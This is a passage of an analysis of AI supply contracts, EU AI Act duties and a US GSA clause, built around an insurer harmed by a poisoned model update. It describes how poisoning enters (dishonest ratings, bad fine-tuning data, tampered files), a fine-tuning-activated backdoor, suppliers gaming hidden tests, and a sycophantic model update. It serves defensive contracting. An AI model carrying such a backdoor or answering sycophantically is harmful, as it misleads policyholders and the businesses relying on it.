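Neither company expressly promises in these terms that a model will keep behaving as it did when the customer tested it. OpenAI comes closest, because it warrants that the service will match its documentation, which includes what the company publishes about its services. If that documentation states that a named version never changes, a customer could argue that a secret change breaches the warranty. That argument would not apply to a poisoned update released openly under a new name. Anthropic has publicly promised not to change the weights behind an existing model ID, but its commercial terms include neither that promise nor a guarantee that the service will match its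 documentation.

If OpenAI breaks its security promise, the customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes, but the cap still applies. Suppose an intruder gets in because OpenAI ignored one of its own security measures, and the altered model generates false promises of cover to 2,000 policyholders. The insurer honours the promises at an average cost of €1,500 and loses €3 million. If the insurer paid OpenAI €200,000 in the previous year, it can recover at most that amount unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

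An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when a third party makes a claim. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers one for harm from a corrupted model's answers. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer also has to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's application or content, and "content" includes the model's answers. Read literally, if a policyholder sued OpenAI over a false answer from a poisoned update, the insurer might have to cover OpenAI's costs. The insurer's liability would be unlimited because the agreement's liability cap does not apply to indemnities, even though the cap would usually limit what OpenAI owes the insurer. Anthropic's customers indemnify it only against claims about data they supplied or uses that its rules prohibit.

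Both companies' promises about training protect the customer's own data, but not the customer from bad data that someone else supplies. A customer can let Anthropic train on its content by switching on Development Partner Mode, described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and the insurer has no say in who else does so. Both companies may also use customers' feedback about their services. It is unclear whether a policyholder's thumbs-down, passed on by the insurer, counts as such feedback or as the insurer's protected content.

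Some arrangements give the customer less protection. If the insurer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform and warns that changes there may materially affect the service. For trial versions, Anthropic limits its liability to the lower of $1,000 or a year's fees, and OpenAI accepts no liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of its agents, so an insurer that let an agent approve claims would find it hard to blame OpenAI for the payments.

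A powerful buyer can get better terms. In April 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement that requires the government's consent before any material reduction in service takes effect. This version also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, although the government guarantees that its applications won't cause claims against OpenAI. If OpenAI weakens its security, the government has five business days after learning of the change to leave the agreement. Under the 2025 standard agreement, the five days run from the change, so a customer could lose the right to leave before hearing about it.

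### What does the AI Act require?

Once the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require a written agreement between any customer that provides a high-risk system and each company that supplies something used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the customer needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

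Under the Act, the insurer's health-pricing tool must resist data poisoning and be monitored after release. The agreement would therefore have to give the insurer what it needs from the supplier to meet both requirements. The household assistant is probably not high-risk, so the article gives the insurer no similar right for that service.

The article exempts companies that publish tools, services, processes or components, except general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. The author of an open-source program for reading documents therefore needs no agreement with the insurer, but the developer of an open-weight language model might need one, even if it has never heard of the insurer.

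In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text, on the European Commission's website, adds "AI model" to the things a supplier might provide under Article 25(4). This may mostly be a clarification, because Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, had already read "components" in the earlier text as including models. The contract still needs its own remedy, because Article 25 itself sets no fines and a fine would not repay the insurer anyway.

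The law leaves the two companies to decide what information is "necessary". The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

### What should the supplier disclose?

Schnurr's paper, which CERRE published in June 2026, suggests how to fill in the details. CERRE's corporate members, including Microsoft, have an interest in how much suppliers must disclose, though the paper states that these members are not responsible for its contents.

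Schnurr recommends that suppliers send some information unprompted, including news of updates, security holes and patches. The insurer cannot ask about a change it doesn't know of. The supplier could also report serious incidents at other customers that use the same model. This would be especially useful against poisoning, because a bank might notice a corrupted answer weeks before the insurer does.

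The insurer would request other information when needed, for example while investigating why its pricing tool had begun to undercharge one broker's clients. Schnurr points out that customers who reach a model over the internet typically have no access to the supplier's logs. The supplier could at least disclose which logs it keeps and share the relevant ones when the customer suspects a risk.

The supplier would share information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. It could publish a general description of the model on its website, listing the versions the description covers, and share test results privately under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator or a trusted third party could examine the most sensitive evidence, such as where the training data came from. For instance, an auditor might read the records of every rating and tell the insurer only whether the supplier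 had screened the ratings.

The contract can set up the auditor's role, since the insurer still receives the result. Sending evidence to a regulator instead of the customer is a bigger change, because Article 25(4) makes the supplier answerable to the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr thinks official guidance would have to specify when sending it to a regulator satisfies the duty.

#### When can a supplier refuse?

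A supplier could decline requests not tied to one of the provider's specific duties. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. This test favours the insurer, because a language model that produces price estimates affects nearly all of the pricing tool's risks.

Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty altogether by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier could not rely on this exclusion if it had knowingly accepted the high-risk use or marketed its model for that purpose. The Act expressly provides for such an exclusion where a customer turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, but Article 25(4) does not. A supplier's general terms could exclude an insurer's pricing tool, so the insurer should have the tool named in the contract.

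The paper's most important proposal limits the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. If the insurer rents the model through a cloud company, the cloud company would have to get information under its contract with the developer. This is practical because the insurer may not know who all the earlier suppliers are. But Article 25(4) mostly does not specify what the cloud company can demand from the developer, so a warning about poisoned data might not reach the insurer.

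### What does the US government ask for?

The US government has put deadlines in writing for its own purchases. In autumn 2026, the GSA issued a clause for contracts in which a language model handles government data. The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its existing purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

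Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe the June draft. It required the contractor to give:

- 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing the model or materially changing it.
- Seven days' notice after identifying a change that materially weakens the model's safety limits, makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or degrades its performance.
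- Immediate notice of an emergency or unplanned change, followed by a description of the available repairs or rollback.
- 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model, with access to its successor for a minimum evaluation period.
- Notice within 72 hours of learning that a company in the supply chain is not following the clause.

The seven-day rule is useful against poisoning because it applies whether a rating attack or an engineer's mistake made the answers worse. But the period starts only when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that rarely tests its model will have few changes to report. A private contract could fix this by requiring the supplier to run agreed tests every week.

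The draft also let the government run its own automated tests without disclosing the questions. A supplier that knew the questions could train the model to do well on them or send them to a clean copy. This protection is incomplete because the questions still pass through the supplier's servers, so the government would need to change the questions regularly.

The draft also required "eyes off" handling, under which the contractor's staff cannot read government data and the logs do not record it. This could make an attack harder to investigate. In 2025, similar privacy limits slowed Anthropic's search for the faults that damaged Claude's answers. The customer can reduce this problem by keeping its own copies of the questions and answers and matching them to the supplier's logs by request number.

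The draft's remedies were modest. The government could suspend the system for poor performance. If the contractor broke a set of rules requiring truthful, nonpartisan answers, the government could also end the contract and charge the contractor for removing the system. The draft capped that charge at a percentage of the contract's value but left the percentage blank. The rule on partisanship covered bias that a contractor introduces on purpose through training data or system prompts, so a contractor deceived by an outsider would apparently not have broken it.

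Suppliers objected to the draft. The contractors' association PSC (2026) said the duties the draft passed down the supply chain were unworkable for open-weight developers, and asked for a phased start. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies with major complaints, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

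The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The GSA clause binds a contractor once the contract includes it. The insurer can't insist on either, but it can copy useful parts. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers borrow the GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer, without assuming they have the government's bargaining power. The insurer gains little from thirty days' notice if it can't try the new version during that time.

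### Which clauses would help?

The clauses below turn the safeguards against poisoning into promises a customer can check. The 30-day and 72-hour periods follow the GSA's June draft. The other numbers are illustrative starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | A measurable version | The supplier's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity controls | The supplier checks signed hashes of the weights, adapters, serving code and prompts whenever a server starts, and every hour after that | Repeated checks slow the service |
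| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of planned changes to the weights or hidden instructions, with access to the new version; notice of emergency changes within 24 hours | Some services update every few hours |
| Version pinning | The weights, compression and settings behind a version name stay the same for 12 months | Old versions occupy expensive processors and may keep known flaws |
| Limits on learning | The supplier trains no shared model on the customer's content or its users' ratings without written consent | Feedback improves the service for everyone |
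| Incident notice | A warning within 72 hours of finding credible signs of tampering, including at another customer | Early warnings may be wrong, or may alert the attacker |
| Logs | For each answer, the supplier records the version of the model, adapter and prompt, and keeps the record for 12 months | Storage costs money, and the records may reveal trade secrets |
| Rollback | The supplier keeps 12 months of earlier versions and can restore one within four hours | An old version may lack recent security fixes |
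| Audit | An independent auditor checks training-data records and release approvals once a year | Thousands of customers might each want an audit |
| Remedies | A refund for the affected period, the cost of correcting bad answers, and a cap of five times the annual fees | One bad update could bring claims from every customer at once |

Several objections have practical answers. Customers can share one auditor's report, as they already can with OpenAI's security audits, though the supplier then chooses and pays the auditor. Logs of version numbers don't have to include conversations. A supplier that updates every few hours could offer customers a pinned version that changes less often, probably at a higher price.

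The four-hour limit for rollback is demanding. OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A supplier that kept the older version ready on its servers could be much faster, but it would pay for computers that are normally idle. An insurer might accept 24 hours if it could switch the assistant off in the meantime.

A strict pinning clause would also prevent the supplier from fixing a dangerous flaw in the pinned model. The contract could allow such a repair if the supplier gives notice the same day, lists the changed files and offers to suspend the service instead. Without those conditions, the supplier could justify any update as a security fix.

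#### A promise about answers

Most of these clauses require the supplier to take precautions, but the insurer could also ask for a commitment about the model's behaviour. Suppose the contract allows the assistant to promise cover that doesn't exist in at most 1% of answers, and the insurer tests each new version with 1,000 questions. A version exactly at the limit will give 10 such answers on average, but may give more by chance. If the contract treats more than 15 as a failure, this version will fail about 5% of the time. A version with a true rate of 2% will fail about 85% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% will almost always fail.

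The supplier will object that the insurer's own prompt and documents also affect the answers, so the contract can fix both for the test, along with the temperature. Passing the test shouldn't excuse the supplier from its other duties, because the model could still contain a backdoor.

#### Who pays?

The cap on liability is probably the hardest clause to negotiate. If the insurer pays €200,000 a year, a cap of five times its annual fees would let it recover up to €1 million of its €3 million loss. But if the supplier had a thousand such customers and one poisoned update harmed them all, it could owe €1 billion, compared with €200 million under a cap of one year's fees. A supplier can reasonably refuse that risk unless it is paid more. The contract could apply the higher cap only when the supplier breaks a specific promise, such as a promise not to load unsigned weights. This would limit the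 supplier's exposure and give it a reason to keep the promise.

A right to a refund or to end the contract is easier to get but worth less. Ending the contract protects the insurer from the next bad answer, but it doesn't pay for the 2,000 floors. A liability cap agreed between the companies cannot reduce what they owe an injured person under the EU's product liability rules.

### Who should answer for poisoned data?

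Suppose a developer supplies its model to a cloud company, which hosts it. An integrator, a firm that builds AI products for other businesses, rents the model from the cloud company, fine-tunes it on insurance conversations, and sells the resulting assistant to the household insurer. A few months later, the assistant starts telling policyholders that they are covered for damage their policies exclude.

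The poisoned data could have entered in three places. A sensible contract gives the main duty in each case to the company that could have prevented the failure.

| How the poison entered | Who could have prevented it | Its main duties | How the others can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the shared model on dishonest ratings | The developer | Limit ratings per account, screen them, test the update and warn the cloud company of problems | The cloud company passes on warnings and keeps the old version; the integrator tests the new one |
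| A contractor sold the integrator bad fine-tuning examples | The integrator | Record who wrote each example, screen the data and compare the fine-tuned model with the original | The cloud company keeps the integrator's adapter away from other customers |
| An intruder altered the integrator's examples in the cloud company's storage | The cloud company | Control access, check the files' hashes before training and report the break-in | The integrator calculates the hashes before it uploads the files |

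This division works best when everyone knows where the poison entered. The developer can do almost nothing about a bad example that the integrator bought, so making the developer pay for it would be unfair. The cloud company can't judge whether an insurance answer is correct, but it can confirm that the file it trains on is the one the integrator sent.

#### Losses that stay with the wrong company

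The insurer has a contract only with the integrator. Suppose the insurer pays the integrator €600,000 a year, and the integrator pays the cloud company €100,000 a year for the model. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. The developer trains the model on dishonest ratings, and the insurer loses €3 million.

If the integrator guaranteed the whole assistant, the insurer can recover €600,000 from it. The integrator can then recover at most €100,000 from the cloud company. Even if the cloud company gets all of that back from the developer, the losses fall like this:

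| Company | Loss with caps of one year's fees | Loss with caps of five years' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | €2.4 million | €0 |
| Integrator | €500,000 | €2.5 million |
| Developer | €100,000 | €500,000 |

Raising every cap fivefold therefore moves most of the loss from the insurer to the integrator, which also did nothing wrong. To make the developer bear the loss, the contracts further up the chain would need much higher caps, based on the harm the model could do rather than on what the integrator pays to use it. If the integrator promised only to take reasonable care with its own work, it has kept its promise and the insurer recovers nothing.

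#### When nobody knows where the poison entered

Each of the three companies holds part of the evidence. The developer has the ratings, the integrator has the examples it bought, and the cloud company has the records of who opened its storage. Each has a reason to blame the others. The contracts could require all three to preserve their records after an incident and show them to one independent investigator. The contracts could also presume that a company caused the failure if it can't produce the records it promised to keep, which would remove the advantage of keeping none.

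These rules still don't cover a failure that none of the companies could reasonably have prevented. For example, the base model might contain a backdoor that only fine-tuning activates, as in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments. The developer might test the model carefully and find nothing, and the cloud company would correctly confirm that the files were genuine. The integrator would then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean examples. If the contracts make companies liable only for failures they could have prevented, the insurer bears the whole loss.

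The insurer could instead ask the integrator to guarantee the assistant whatever the cause of a fault. The insurer would then have one company to claim from and wouldn't have to prove where the poison entered. But a small integrator might not have €3 million, and it would have to buy insurance against faults in a model it can't inspect.
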